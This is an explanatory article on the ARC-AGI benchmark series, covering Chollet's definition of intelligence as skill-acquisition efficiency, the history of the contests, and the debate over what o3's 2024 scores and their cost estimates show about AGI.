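# ARC-AGI results as evidence for AGI claims and as criteria for settling them

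## What ARC-AGI is and how it became a public test of AGI

ARC-AGI (Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence) is a series of puzzle benchmarks for AI systems. François Chollet, a Google researcher at the time and the creator of the deep-learning library Keras, released the first version in 2019. His accompanying paper defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which is roughly how much new skill a system gains for the prior knowledge and experience it uses. ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) consist of static grid puzzles, while ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) consists of interactive games without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, maintains the benchmark, verifies scores and runs prize competitions.

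Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no settled definition. The ARC Prize Foundation's technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines it as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. *ARC-AGI Series*, the foundation's overview of the benchmark, rejects a popular alternative, which defines AGI as a system that can automate most economically valuable work. With enough training data, developers can make a system skilled at particular jobs, and this hides how well it copes with anything new. People on both sides of the argument over whether AGI has arrived cite ARC-AGI scores, although the foundation has long held that passing the benchmark would not prove it.

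### A grid puzzle, step by step

In an ARC-AGI-1 task, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured input and output grids, usually about three. The same unstated rule turns each input into its output. The solver has to work out the rule and produce the output for a new input. Each grid measures up to 30 by 30 cells and uses up to ten colours.

In an invented task on five-by-five grids, the first example's input is black except for a red cell at the top of the second column and a grey row along the bottom. In the output, red runs down the second column and stops just above the grey. Several rules fit this example: paint the second column red, draw a line four cells long, or extend the coloured cell downward until something blocks it. In the second example, a blue cell sits at the top of the fourth column and the grey row lies across the middle of the grid. The output has blue in only the top two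 cells of the fourth column, so of these rules only the third fits both examples.

The test input has a green cell in the top left corner and a yellow cell in the top right. A grey bar covers only the three leftmost columns of the fourth row. Neither example had two coloured cells or an incomplete bar. Someone who has grasped the rule fills three cells with green, down to the bar, and extends the yellow to the bottom edge. A program that had only learned to look for a full grey row would get the yellow column wrong.

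The solver needs little knowledge beyond the ideas that a coloured cell is an object, that objects can block each other, and that down is a direction. The foundation calls such ideas core knowledge priors, after the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke's theory that people are born with them or acquire them very early. It keeps language and cultural symbols out of the tasks because a puzzle in English would mostly test whether people can read English. By the foundation's figures, people take about 30 seconds on an average ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 seconds on an average ARC-AGI-2 task.

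The format was also designed to block two shortcuts. Each task has its own rule, so a system should not be able to look up a remembered answer, and three examples are far too few for the statistical pattern-fitting that machine learning usually relies on. This works only if the system has not already seen the tasks, or a great many like them.

### Public and hidden tasks

ARC-AGI-1 has 800 public tasks, 400 for training and 400 for evaluation. A good score on them is weak evidence, since training data taken from large parts of the internet may include the tasks and their solutions. Chollet therefore kept another 100 tasks private. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1*, this fully private set determined the final rankings of the 2020, 2022, 2023 and 2024 contests.

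The technical paper *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) describes how the 2025 contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, keeps its tasks secret. Entrants submit their programs, and Kaggle runs them on a server with four graphics processors and no internet connection, so entrants never receive the tasks. The lack of internet access also excludes the best-known commercial models, which run only on their makers' machines.

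For those models the foundation added a semi-private set of 100 tasks in mid-2024. It sends the tasks to a model through the company's interface and collects the answers. The set is only semi-private because the company's servers receive each puzzle, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (the web page for the second version) acknowledges that outside parties may have had limited exposure to the tasks this way. The score that a company announces for a new model normally comes from this set, not from the hidden set used to decide contests.

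Scores from different ARC-AGI-1 evaluation sets were hard to compare. After the 2024 contest, ARC Prize reported anecdotal evidence that the public, semi-private and private sets differed in difficulty for people. For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation tested candidate tasks on more than 400 members of the public in San Diego and kept only those that at least two people had solved within two attempts. It built three evaluation sets of 120 tasks each, one public, one semi-private and one fully private. It expects a system's scores on the three sets to lie within one percentage point of each other if the system has not overfitted to the public tasks.

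Keeping the test tasks secret stops developers from copying answers, but it doesn't stop targeted training, which means training a system before the test on published ARC tasks or imitations of them.

### Five slow years

In 2019, Chollet hypothesized that existing methods would not easily beat the benchmark. He tested this with a 2020 Kaggle contest that offered $20,000 in prizes and drew 913 teams. The winner, known as "icecuber", solved about 20% of the private tasks.

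The winning program used a library of hand-written grid operations, such as mirroring, cropping or recolouring a shape, and did not learn in the usual sense. For each task, it tried very many combinations of these operations, searching for ones that turned the example inputs into their outputs, and applied those to the test grid. Most solvers over the next three years used this method, called program search.

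In the history on its website, ARC Prize describes the low score of 2020 as the first strong evidence that Chollet's ideas were "directionally correct". That reading is generous. The contest showed that the methods of the time did badly on these puzzles, but it could not show that a method that did well would be intelligent, and the best entry was a brute-force search. The foundation later took a similar view of the older tasks. It estimated that plain enumeration could reach up to 50% on ARC-AGI-1, and when it built the evaluation sets for ARC-AGI-2, it removed every task that any 2020 entrant had solved.

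Chollet then ran two more contests, called ARCathon, with Lab42, a non-profit AI laboratory in Davos. Each offered $100,000 in prizes. In 2022, 118 teams from 47 countries entered, and the winner, Michael Hodel, later wrote one of the strongest special-purpose programming languages for ARC puzzles. In 2023, more than 265 teams took part, and two tied for first place with 30% each, which brought the improvement in the best result to ten points over four years of contests.

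Language models did far worse over the same period. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, GPT-4 scored near zero, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). The foundation estimates that the scale of such models grew 50,000-fold between 2019 and late 2024. Their scores on exams and coding tests rose steeply in those years, but they barely improved on ARC's puzzles, which people found easy. This was hard to reconcile with the view that scale alone would produce AGI. Chollet argued that a language model stores a huge number of patterns and retrieves the one that fits the prompt, so it has nothing to retrieve when a puzzle follows a new rule.

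On this account, these models lacked any real use of test-time compute, the computation a system does while answering a question rather than during training. A reasoning model uses it to write out intermediate steps, trying an idea and checking it before committing to an answer. The amount varies widely. On one ARC puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning, while its Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000. Another use of test-time compute is test-time training, in which a system keeps adjusting its own parameters on the examples in the puzzle it is solving. That technique produced the breakthrough in the 2024 contest, where the top score on the private set reached 53.5%.

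### From contest to yardstick

The 2024 contest was much larger than its predecessors. Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop announced it on 11 June 2024 as ARC Prize, offering more than $1 million for open-source solutions. The best score at the time was 34%. One of the goals in the launch post was to "popularize an objective measure of AGI progress" (ARC Prize, 2024).

The post was also a polemic. It opened by claiming that progress towards AGI had stalled, blamed the large laboratories for closing off their research, and complained that regulators were considering roadblocks because they mistakenly believed AGI was imminent. Its main evidence was the low scores on ARC-AGI. From the day it was first widely publicised, ARC-AGI was therefore part of an argument about how near AGI was, and the people who ran the test had taken a side. That doesn't make the scores wrong, but it helps explain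 why the public so readily took a later rise in them as news about AGI.

The publicity worked. One day after the launch, ARC Prize (2024) counted 675,000 views on social media and 700 entrants on Kaggle, and by the end of the year 1,430 teams had taken part. In December 2024, OpenAI featured ARC-AGI-1 as the leading benchmark for its new reasoning model o3, which scored far above any earlier system, and Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize joined the company's livestream to present the result. Three weeks later, the organisers announced that they were turning the project into a non-profit foundation with Kamradt as president. They wrote in the announcement that the benchmark had been "relatively obscure" until the o3 test, but now, according to ARC Prize (2025), "nearly everyone in tech has heard of it". The organisers wanted it to become a standard for academia, industry and policy.

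OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all reported ARC-AGI results on their model cards in 2025 (ARC Prize, 2025). A model card is the document in which a company describes a new model's abilities and limits. The company chooses most of what goes on it, so including ARC-AGI results shows that each company thought customers and critics would look for them, but not that it accepted the foundation's definition of AGI.

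### The three versions

By then the foundation was already replacing the test. It chooses tasks that are "easy for humans, hard for AI", and a task that qualifies one year may no longer qualify the next. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the gap between current AI and human-level AGI as a moving target that calls for new versions of the test as AI improves.

| Version | Date | Format | What the designers meant it to test |
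|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Static puzzles on grids of up to 30 by 30 cells, with a few worked examples | Inferring a new rule from very little data |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | The same format, with harder rules | Reasoning in several steps: rules that interact, rules that depend on context, shapes that stand for something |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Turn-based games on a 64 by 64 grid, with no instructions and no stated goal | Exploring, modelling how an environment works, finding the goal, planning |

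ARC-AGI-2's designers studied where reasoning systems failed and wrote new tasks to target those failures. A very low score in the month a version appears therefore partly reflects how the foundation picked the tasks. How fast scores rise afterwards, and by what means, is more informative.

ARC-AGI-3 differs most from the 2019 format. The player sees a coloured grid and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels build on what the player learned earlier. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that there were 135 games at launch and that people with no prior knowledge solved all of them.

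A language model needs a harness to play a game. The harness is the software that feeds the model observations, keeps its memory and passes on its actions. OpenAI's post *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) compares the official harness with one of the company's own. Publishing this comparison suggests that OpenAI cared how the harness affected its results and expected other people to pay attention to them.

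### ARC-AGI-3 in the press

The foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026 at the San Francisco headquarters of Y Combinator, a start-up investor. The programme, as given in ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), included a conversation between Chollet and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, on measuring intelligence on the way to AGI. The news site Semafor described the test in stronger terms, reporting that the foundation said it would warn when true AGI arrived. Semafor added that such a warning could be useful because the physicist who coined the term and the chief executive of Nvidia had both recently declared that AGI was already here. It thus presented ARC-AGI-3 as a way to settle rival claims about whether AGI had arrived.

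The foundation has described ARC-AGI in conflicting ways. On its web pages, it calls ARC-AGI-1 an "AGI yardstick" and presents the series as the only benchmark that measures progress towards general intelligence. But in its December 2024 report on o3, it said that the benchmark was "not an acid test for AGI" and that its staff had repeated this dozens of times that year. A reader who has seen only the first descriptions could reasonably conclude that a high enough score would show that a system is AGI.

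Chollet told Fast Company that any rapid improvement on the new games would be real progress towards AGI. But the games require only a few minutes of learning and very simple models of cause and effect, whereas a person keeps learning for decades. Asked what a near-perfect score would mean, he said in Fast Company Middle East's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models* that it would be a step in the right direction, "but you cannot say this is human level."

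## Skill-acquisition efficiency, and how much of it a score measures

Chollet's caution about high scores follows from his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which introduced the benchmark. He argued that skill at a task does not show intelligence, because developers can give a system that skill through built-in knowledge or training data. They can build in knowledge by writing rules, such as those for judging chess positions, or supply so much training data that the system has already met something close to every situation in the test. Either way, much of the credit for the performance belongs to the developers.

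*ARC-AGI-3* describes an extreme example, a program released by the foundation that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human players' moves. The program has perfect skill at those games without having learned anything about them.

Chollet therefore defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which takes into account what a system knew beforehand, how much experience it had while learning, and how far the test departed from that experience. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, presents this as a break with the rival definitions, which all treat intelligence as an amount of performance.

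### The formula

Chollet formalized the definition using algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in something by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A million zeros in a row contain little information because a very short program can print them. He wrote H(s) for the length of the shortest program that produces s, and H(s|r) for the length of the shortest program that does so given r as input.

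In slightly simplified notation, the intelligence of a system over a scope of tasks is

$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\mathrm{Avg}}\left[\,\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p_C \,\frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}}\right]$$

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| T ∈ scope | Scope of tasks | The tasks on which someone wants to judge the system |
| θ | Skill threshold | The level of skill that counts as having learned the task |
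| ω | Weight | How much the evaluator values skill at this task |
| C | Curriculum | A sequence of training situations and feedback; the sum covers only those after which the system reaches the threshold |
| p | Probability | How likely that curriculum is |
| GD | Generalization difficulty | The share of the solution that the training material leaves open |
| P | Priors | The share of the solution that the system contains before training |
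| E | Experience | The share of the solution that training adds to what the system already had |

The fraction matters most, and it is high when a system starts with little relevant knowledge, receives little more, and solves a task even though its training left most of the solution undetermined.

In the puzzle described earlier, where colour runs down a column until something blocks it, a program that looks for a full grey row reproduces both examples but fails on the test input. Chollet's generalization difficulty measures this kind of gap by comparing the shortest program that does best on the training examples with the shortest program that succeeds on the test. The difficulty is close to 0 if the first program provides nearly everything needed to write the second, and 1 if it provides nothing useful.

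### Two systems with the same skill

Suppose that the shortest program that solves a task is 100 bits long, and that Systems A and B both solve it. Each starts with basic ideas about objects and space that supply 40 of the bits. System A then sees three examples, which supply another 30, and it has to generalize to get the last 30. System B sees the same examples, but only after practising on thousands of very similar tasks. The practice and examples together supply 55 bits, so it has to generalize to get only 5. A programmer who knew the rule has written the whole solution into System C. To keep the arithmetic simple, each system has one possible curriculum, and the weight and the threshold are both 1.

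| System | Priors (P) | Experience (E) | Generalization difficulty (GD) | GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: three examples | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| B: thousands of similar tasks | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| C: solution written in | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A test that records only success gives all three the same mark. By the formula, A is about eight times as intelligent as B on this task, and C is not intelligent at all. It doesn't matter whether B's developers ran the thousands of practice tasks before or after the official start of training, because the formula adds priors (information from before the start) to experience (information from after it).

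### New to the system and new to its makers

Chollet grades systems by how much novelty they can handle. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible position faces no novelty, so it doesn't generalize at all. An image classifier that recognises cats in photographs it has never seen shows local generalization, which means handling new cases of a familiar task. Broad generalization covers a family of related tasks, including unforeseen situations. One of Chollet's examples is a household robot that can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Extreme generalization means handling tasks that share only abstract features with anything met before, and the only known examples are living things, especially humans.

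A task can be new to a program but familiar to its developers. Chollet calls a system's ability to handle situations it has not met system-centric generalization. Developer-aware generalization is stricter, because the situations must also be new to the developers. His formula applies this stricter standard by measuring how much of the solution remains given both the training material and the system's initial state, so whatever the developers built into the system lowers the difficulty.

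The hidden puzzles in the 2020 contest were new to the winner's program, but he had been free to study hundreds of public ones before deciding which grid operations to include. Some of the program's success on the hidden puzzles therefore came from his own generalization from the public ones.

The foundation wants its official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard to report developer-aware generalization. It looks for systems that nobody has specially prepared for the games, and compares them to a person who walks into its testing centre without having heard of ARC-AGI-3. The grid puzzles could hardly meet that standard after 2019, because every developer knew the format by then, even if a puzzle's rule was new.

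### Core knowledge priors

A fair comparison also needs some limit on what the test-takers know at the start. ARC Prize distinguishes fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems, from crystallized intelligence, which relies on accumulated knowledge. To test the first without the second, the designers restrict the tasks to core knowledge priors. Chollet listed four kinds in 2019:

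- **Objects.** Cells that belong together form a thing, which persists when something covers it and can affect other things by touching them.
- **Agents and goals.** Some objects behave as if they were trying to get somewhere.
- **Numbers.** People can count small quantities, compare them, and do simple addition and subtraction.
- **Geometry and topology.** This covers lines, symmetry and rotation, and the difference between inside and outside.

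The list in *ARC-AGI-3* is a little different. Basic physics, such as gravity, momentum and bouncing, has its own entry, while counting has gone.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report on that year's contest, states that children typically acquire the core knowledge needed for the tasks before the age of four. A machine does not acquire it by growing up, so the designers wrote the public training tasks to expose test-takers to all of it. This is reasonable for a program that starts with no notion of an object. But it makes some practice on ARC tasks part of the design, and it is hard to say where teaching the basics ends and targeted training begins.

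### From the formula to a success rate

Nobody can calculate the formula exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that does a given job. Someone who finds a short program cannot, in general, rule out a much shorter one. Gurevich (2024) adds, in the column *On a measure of intelligence*, that no computable function can even approximate these lengths to within a fixed margin.

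Gurevich also objects that the results depend on the choice of programming language. Switching from one general-purpose language to another changes program lengths by no more than a constant. Theorists usually treat this as harmless, but generalization difficulty is a ratio of two lengths, and adding a constant to both changes it. In Gurevich's example, the lengths are 1 and 100 in one language, so the difficulty is 0.01. In a second language, every length is a million bits greater, so the same task has lengths of 1,000,001 and 1,000,100 and a difficulty of almost 1.

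A language that wasteful is contrived, and Gurevich grants that one could in principle choose a sensible language in advance. Even then, the lengths of the shortest programs would be uncomputable. He concludes that the mathematics is not important to Chollet's approach and can serve as inspiration. That seems right, because the argument that developers can raise a system's skill by adding training data or built-in knowledge doesn't depend on the mathematics.

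ARC's designers avoid the calculation by trying to make each system's priors and experience equal instead of measuring them. Every task requires only core knowledge, and every test-taker gets the same few examples. The designers then count how many tasks the system solves. In the 2019 paper, Chollet wrote that one weakness of ARC is that it doesn't quantify the generalization difficulty of its tasks.

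The formula shows when this shortcut is sound. A task that the system fails adds nothing to the total, because no curriculum brought the system up to the threshold. A task that it solves adds the weight times the threshold times GD/(P + E). If that amount is the same number k for every task, a system that solves a share s of the tasks has

$$I = k \cdot s$$

and its success rate is proportional to its intelligence in Chollet's sense. To compare two systems by their success rates, k must also be the same for both. In the toy example, k was 0.43 for System A and 0.05 for System B. If those figures held across a whole test, A would come out ahead even if it solved 20% of the tasks and B solved all of them.

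The shortcut also assumes that a system has learned the rule if it produces a correct grid. To solve a grid puzzle, a system must give an exact answer within two attempts, usually for a single test input, and a wrong rule can sometimes produce the right grid. *PotARCin* (2026) tests whether a system can apply the rule it inferred for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle to closely related inputs.

### When a score tracks efficiency

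A success rate tracks skill-acquisition efficiency only if the tasks are new, the systems have comparable priors, and evaluators count the resources each system uses.

Training on close copies of the test tasks raises a system's priors and lowers the generalization difficulty, so k falls even as the score rises. ARC-AGI-3's designers checked novelty with a practical test that resembles Chollet's H(s|r). They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions put end to end. This test keeps the games distinct from each other, but it can't show whether a model has practised on similar material elsewhere, which the foundation believes happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2.

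It is harder to establish that people and models have comparable priors. *ARC-AGI-3* claims that no prior knowledge or learned heuristics help with ARC-AGI-1. That claim is too strong, because the same paper explains how training on millions of generated tasks could remove the need to adapt during the test. A model can also lack priors that people have. People see shapes and colours, while a language model often receives the grid as rows of numbers, so it may fail because it perceives the grid poorly, even if it would learn the rule quickly once it perceived the grid well.

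It is unclear what would count as equal experience for a person and a machine. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, says the words in a definition should mean the same thing for humans and machines, and gives "memory" as one that may not, because an engineer can add memory to a computer but not to a person. "Experience" has the same problem. A person takes the test after years of seeing and handling things, while a language model takes it after training on an enormous amount of text. There is no common unit for measuring the two. Comparing two models with similar training is therefore safer than comparing either with a person.

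Chollet's 2019 formula counts information but not computation. If System A had found its rule by testing ten billion candidate programs against the three examples, its value would still be 0.43, because blind search needs very little knowledge or data. Chollet noted that one might also count computation, time, energy and risk, but he left them out. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a high ARC-AGI score need not reflect intelligence, because a system can reach one by generating possible solutions in bulk. Anyone who accepts this objection has to amend Chollet's formula as well as his test.

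The foundation has made such an amendment in practice. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots scores against cost per task and calls the relation between them "a key measure of efficiency". *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmark, found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000.

Cost per task does not account for what developers build into a solver. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, present a solver without any neural network that scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks for $0.000035 per task. They put this on a par with the top three private scores of 2025, at less than a five-thousandth of the cost. The scores are not directly comparable, since anyone could study the public tasks. Even on hidden tasks, the low cost would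 not show that the solver had learned efficiently from little, because its search relies on built-in pattern-matchers based on core knowledge, and the cost covers only the 30 seconds of computing per task.

The foundation also counts the moves a player makes in ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes cost efficiency (how much computation a system uses) from action efficiency (how much experience of the game it needs). The number of moves is the closest thing in the series to a measurement of E in Chollet's formula, and nothing in the reported results measures P.

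### From a definition of intelligence to a definition of AGI

The 2019 formula treats intelligence as a matter of degree and sets no threshold for general intelligence. A definition of AGI needs one, and ARC Prize bases it on human performance. Its overview page defines AGI as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans, and offers Chollet's definition of intelligence as a more formal statement of this. The definition in *ARC-AGI-3* is stricter because it requires human efficiency across every skill a person can acquire.

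These definitions can lead to different conclusions about the same system. Chollet's formula applies to whatever scope of tasks the evaluator chooses, so it can describe a system's intelligence at grid puzzles alone. The 2026 definition of AGI fixes the scope at everything a person can learn, and a few dozen hidden games are a tiny sample of that.

The measures also count different resources. The 2019 formula counts everything relevant that the system knew before the test. The 2026 definition mentions only efficiency, which could refer to examples, hours, electricity or money. For ARC-AGI-3, the designers made what they call an "opinionated decision" to combine data, time, computation and risk into one measure, the number of actions. Suppose a model learns a new game in fewer moves than a person because its training included many similar games. It has matched human efficiency as ARC-AGI-3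 measures it, but may have done poorly by the 2019 formula. Two people could therefore cite the same score for and against human-level learning, and both could be right under different definitions from the foundation itself.

Some critics doubt that learning efficiency is the right thing to measure. Gurevich accepts it as a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it. When he presented Chollet's definition to Leslie Valiant, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, Valiant asked what real-world phenomenon Chollet's model corresponds to. The foundation would presumably answer that it is the human ability to pick up unfamiliar skills quickly. That ability is real, but it covers far more than grid puzzles.

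*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns of a related danger, that a definition tied closely to one class of abstraction puzzle may end up measuring aptitude for those puzzles. The warning applies more to the test than to the 2019 definition, which leaves the choice of tasks open. The paper also finds the definition unclear on whether a system must set its own goals or only solve tasks on request. ARC-AGI-3 addresses this only in part, because the player has to work out what counts as winning, but the game's designers have already chosen that goal.

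## Cost per task and the o3 result of December 2024

ARC Prize began requiring a cost figure with every reported score in December 2024, when it tested OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The model could use a modest or an enormous amount of computation on a puzzle, and its score depended on how much it used. Four months later OpenAI released a different model under the same name, so ARC Prize now calls the version it tested o3-preview.

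At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize ran o3 in two configurations that differed in the number of samples, or separate attempts at the same puzzle.

| Tasks | Samples per task | Score | Total tokens | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private (100) | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | 335,000 |
| Semi-private (100) | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | 57 million |
| Public (400) | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | 278,000 |
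| Public (400) | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | 24 million |

OpenAI's previous reasoning model, o1, had reached about 32%. The 75.7% result stayed within ARC Prize's $10,000 spending limit and took first place on its public leaderboard. The 87.5% result used about 172 times as much computation and cost far more than the limit. ARC Prize also said that a large ensemble of low-compute Kaggle entries could reach a similar score more cheaply, with 81% on the private tasks.

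On the semi-private set, each attempt produced about 56,000 tokens in both configurations, so the extra computation went into more attempts rather than longer ones. On the public set, the expensive run used only 86 times as many tokens as the cheap one, half of what the number of attempts implies. ARC Prize's report does not explain this discrepancy.

### What the run cost

OpenAI had not set a price for o3, so every published cost is a token count multiplied by a guessed price. ARC Prize's original report put the cheap run on the 400 public tasks at $6,677, or about $17 per task. It gave no cost for the expensive run, but said it used 172 times as much compute, which implies about $2,900 per task. The semi-private tasks needed more tokens, costing about $20 each in the cheap run, which implies about $3,400 each in the expensive one. Early press reports used figures in this range.

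On 24 March 2025, the foundation began estimating o3's cost from the price of o1-pro, then OpenAI's most expensive model. That price was ten times the rate the foundation had previously assumed, so the estimate for the expensive run rose to about $30,000 per puzzle. Mike Knoop told TechCrunch that o1-pro was a closer comparison because of the amount of test-time compute involved, but was "still a proxy". On 10 December 2025, the foundation switched to the price of o3-pro, and the estimate fell to $4,560.

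The token counts for the semi-private set reproduce all three estimates:

| Date of estimate | Price per million tokens | Cheap run, per task | Expensive run, per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | about $60 | $20 | $3,400 |
| March 2025 (o1-pro price) | about $600 | $200 | $34,000 |
| December 2025 (o3-pro price) | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

Anyone who cites a cost from ARC Prize's results table should check which token price it is based on. The row for the cheap public run still shows $66,772, or $167 per task, which matches the March price. At $80 per million tokens, the run would cost about $8,900, or $22 per task.

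After the March revision, the 87.5% result disappeared from the leaderboard chart. Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle* quotes the foundation's note that the chart showed only systems that "required less than $10,000 to run". Toby Ord (2025), a senior researcher at Oxford University, read this as a limit per task. His reading fits the timing, because the new estimate had just put the cost of the 87.5% run above $10,000 per task.

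But the limit in the December announcement applied to a whole run. The expensive run never met it, since 100 tasks at $3,400 each cost $340,000. The cheap run would also have failed at the March price, which put it at about $20,000, yet the foundation kept it on the chart. At the o3-pro price it costs $2,680 and qualifies again. Its eligibility for first place therefore depended on which other product's price the foundation used as a stand-in.

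### Chollet's account of the mechanism

o3 used up to 57 million tokens on a puzzle that most people solve in under a minute. Chollet offered an explanation in ARC Prize's report but labelled it speculation, because OpenAI had not disclosed how o3 worked.

Chollet regards the patterns stored in a language model as small programs. To solve a new puzzle, the model has to combine some of them into a program it doesn't yet have. He conjectured that o3 does this by searching through chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning the model writes before it answers. A chain of thought that describes how to transform the grid serves as a program written in English. In his account, the underlying language model generates promising chains, a second model presumably evaluates them, and the search backtracks when a line of reasoning fails. He compared this to AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program,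 which looks ahead along the moves that its neural network rates most highly.

If he was right, the cost comes from exploring a great many paths. He also saw two weaknesses in the method. First, another model has to evaluate a program written in English, and it may do so wrongly on unfamiliar puzzles, whereas a program written in code can be tested by running it on the example grids. Second, o3 depended on chains of thought that people had written and labelled, while AlphaZero learned by playing against itself.

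The published figures aren't enough to determine whether the conjecture is correct. The constant 56,000 tokens per attempt suggests that the 1,024 attempts were independent repetitions, not branches of one long search, but each attempt could still have included a guided search.

### The o3 that OpenAI released

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed it was a different model from o3-preview, with less test-time compute available, and that it accepted images and was tuned for chat and other products. OpenAI also confirmed that, unlike o3-preview, the released model was not trained directly on ARC tasks, although some indirect exposure was likely.

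The released model scored 41% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. At medium effort it returned answers to 93 of the 100 tasks, and the foundation marked the other seven wrong. The model scored below 3% on ARC-AGI-2.

At high effort it answered only 37 of the 100 tasks and got 82% of those right. That score looks close to o3-preview's results, but the foundation left it off the leaderboard. Answers that came back sooner were more often correct, and the unanswered tasks tended to be ones that weaker settings also failed. If missing answers had been counted as wrong, as they were for the medium run, it would have scored about 30%.

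The released o3's best complete result was 34 points below the 87.5% reported in December 2024. The 87.5% score is evidence about an unreleased system, run at a level of spending that OpenAI never offered to customers.

The released models were much cheaper. According to The Decoder, o4-mini, a smaller model from the same release, scored 21% at about five cents per task, while o1-pro had cost about eleven dollars per task for a comparable score.

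### Does a high price count against intelligence?

Ord argued for counting cost in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), an essay about the charts that companies use to present such results. These charts plot score against cost, with cost on a logarithmic scale where each step is a tenfold increase. A straight line therefore means that each tenfold increase in cost raises the score by the same amount, even though it looks like steady progress. Ord calls this pattern the "characteristic signature of brute force".

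He acknowledges that it isn't proof of brute force, because refined methods can have exponential costs too, but a chart of this kind can't rule brute force out either. In *Large Language Monkeys*, another team ran ordinary language models up to thousands of times on each problem and kept the best answer. Their results between about 20% and 80% also formed nearly straight lines.

The comparison between o1 and o3 has the same problem, because even the cheap o3 run used more than ten times as much computation as the cheapest o1 run, and no test compared the two models at the same cost. Ord concluded that the results were weak evidence that progress had sped up. After the March repricing, he noted that o3 now lay barely above the trend for o1. He calculated that the expensive run produced about 43 million words per puzzle, roughly the length of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, for puzzles that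 his ten-year-old could solve in about four minutes.

Chollet argued in ARC Prize's report that o3 must contain something new, because nobody could have obtained these scores by spending more on GPT-4, though he did not think o3 was AGI. His argument answers the claim that money alone produced the result, but it leaves open how much of the 87.5% came from what was new in o3 and how much from 1,024 attempts.

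The dollar figure is a poor measure of intelligence. The estimated price of o3-preview's answers rose tenfold between December 2024 and March 2025, although the answers did not change. Price depends on chips, electricity and what a company decides to charge. If somebody could simulate a person's brain in full detail for $10,000 per puzzle, the simulated person would be as clever as the original. If hardware were cheap and fast enough, a blind search could solve any grid puzzle for a cent, but it would be no cleverer than before.

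The amount of computation is more informative because it reflects the method, and how quickly it grows as scores rise is more informative still. On the semi-private set, o3-preview gained 11.8 points for 172 times the computation, or about five points for each tenfold increase. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* finds a gain of about 15 points per tenfold increase in cost across systems that disclosed their costs. Part of the difference arises because any score flattens as it nears 100%, but o3-preview's last twelve points still look more like the result of repetition than of insight. Ord proposes plotting a model's scores over a range of budgets, alongside those of a brute-force method and of humans. If a model's scores climb more steeply than its predecessor's, or level off at a higher point, the model has improved in a way that extra spending can't reproduce.

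The ARC Prize Foundation makes a similar demand on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* page, saying that true intelligence solves problems "efficiently with minimal resources". The leaderboard connects each model's results at different reasoning levels, so readers can see where more reasoning stops helping.

### Putting a price on human effort

A machine's cost per task has to be high or low compared with something, and the usual comparison is a person. Published estimates of the human price vary widely:

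- ARC Prize paid people about $5 per task.
- Ord put the price of an untrained person at $3.
- *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* arrived at $0.30 to $0.60, for one to two minutes' work at a median wage.

The foundation's estimate of 30 seconds for an average ARC-AGI-1 task would bring the last figure down to about $0.15. Whether human work is priced at $0.15 or $5 per task made no difference to the verdict on o3-preview's expensive run, which cost about 900 times the higher figure, but it matters a great deal for newer models. The survey reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 84.7% on ARC-AGI-1 for $0.17 per task, a thirtieth of what ARC Prize paid people and roughly equal to the lowest human estimate. This is hard to reconcile with the survey's claim that AI systems cost 10 to 100 times as much as human thought for comparable performance.

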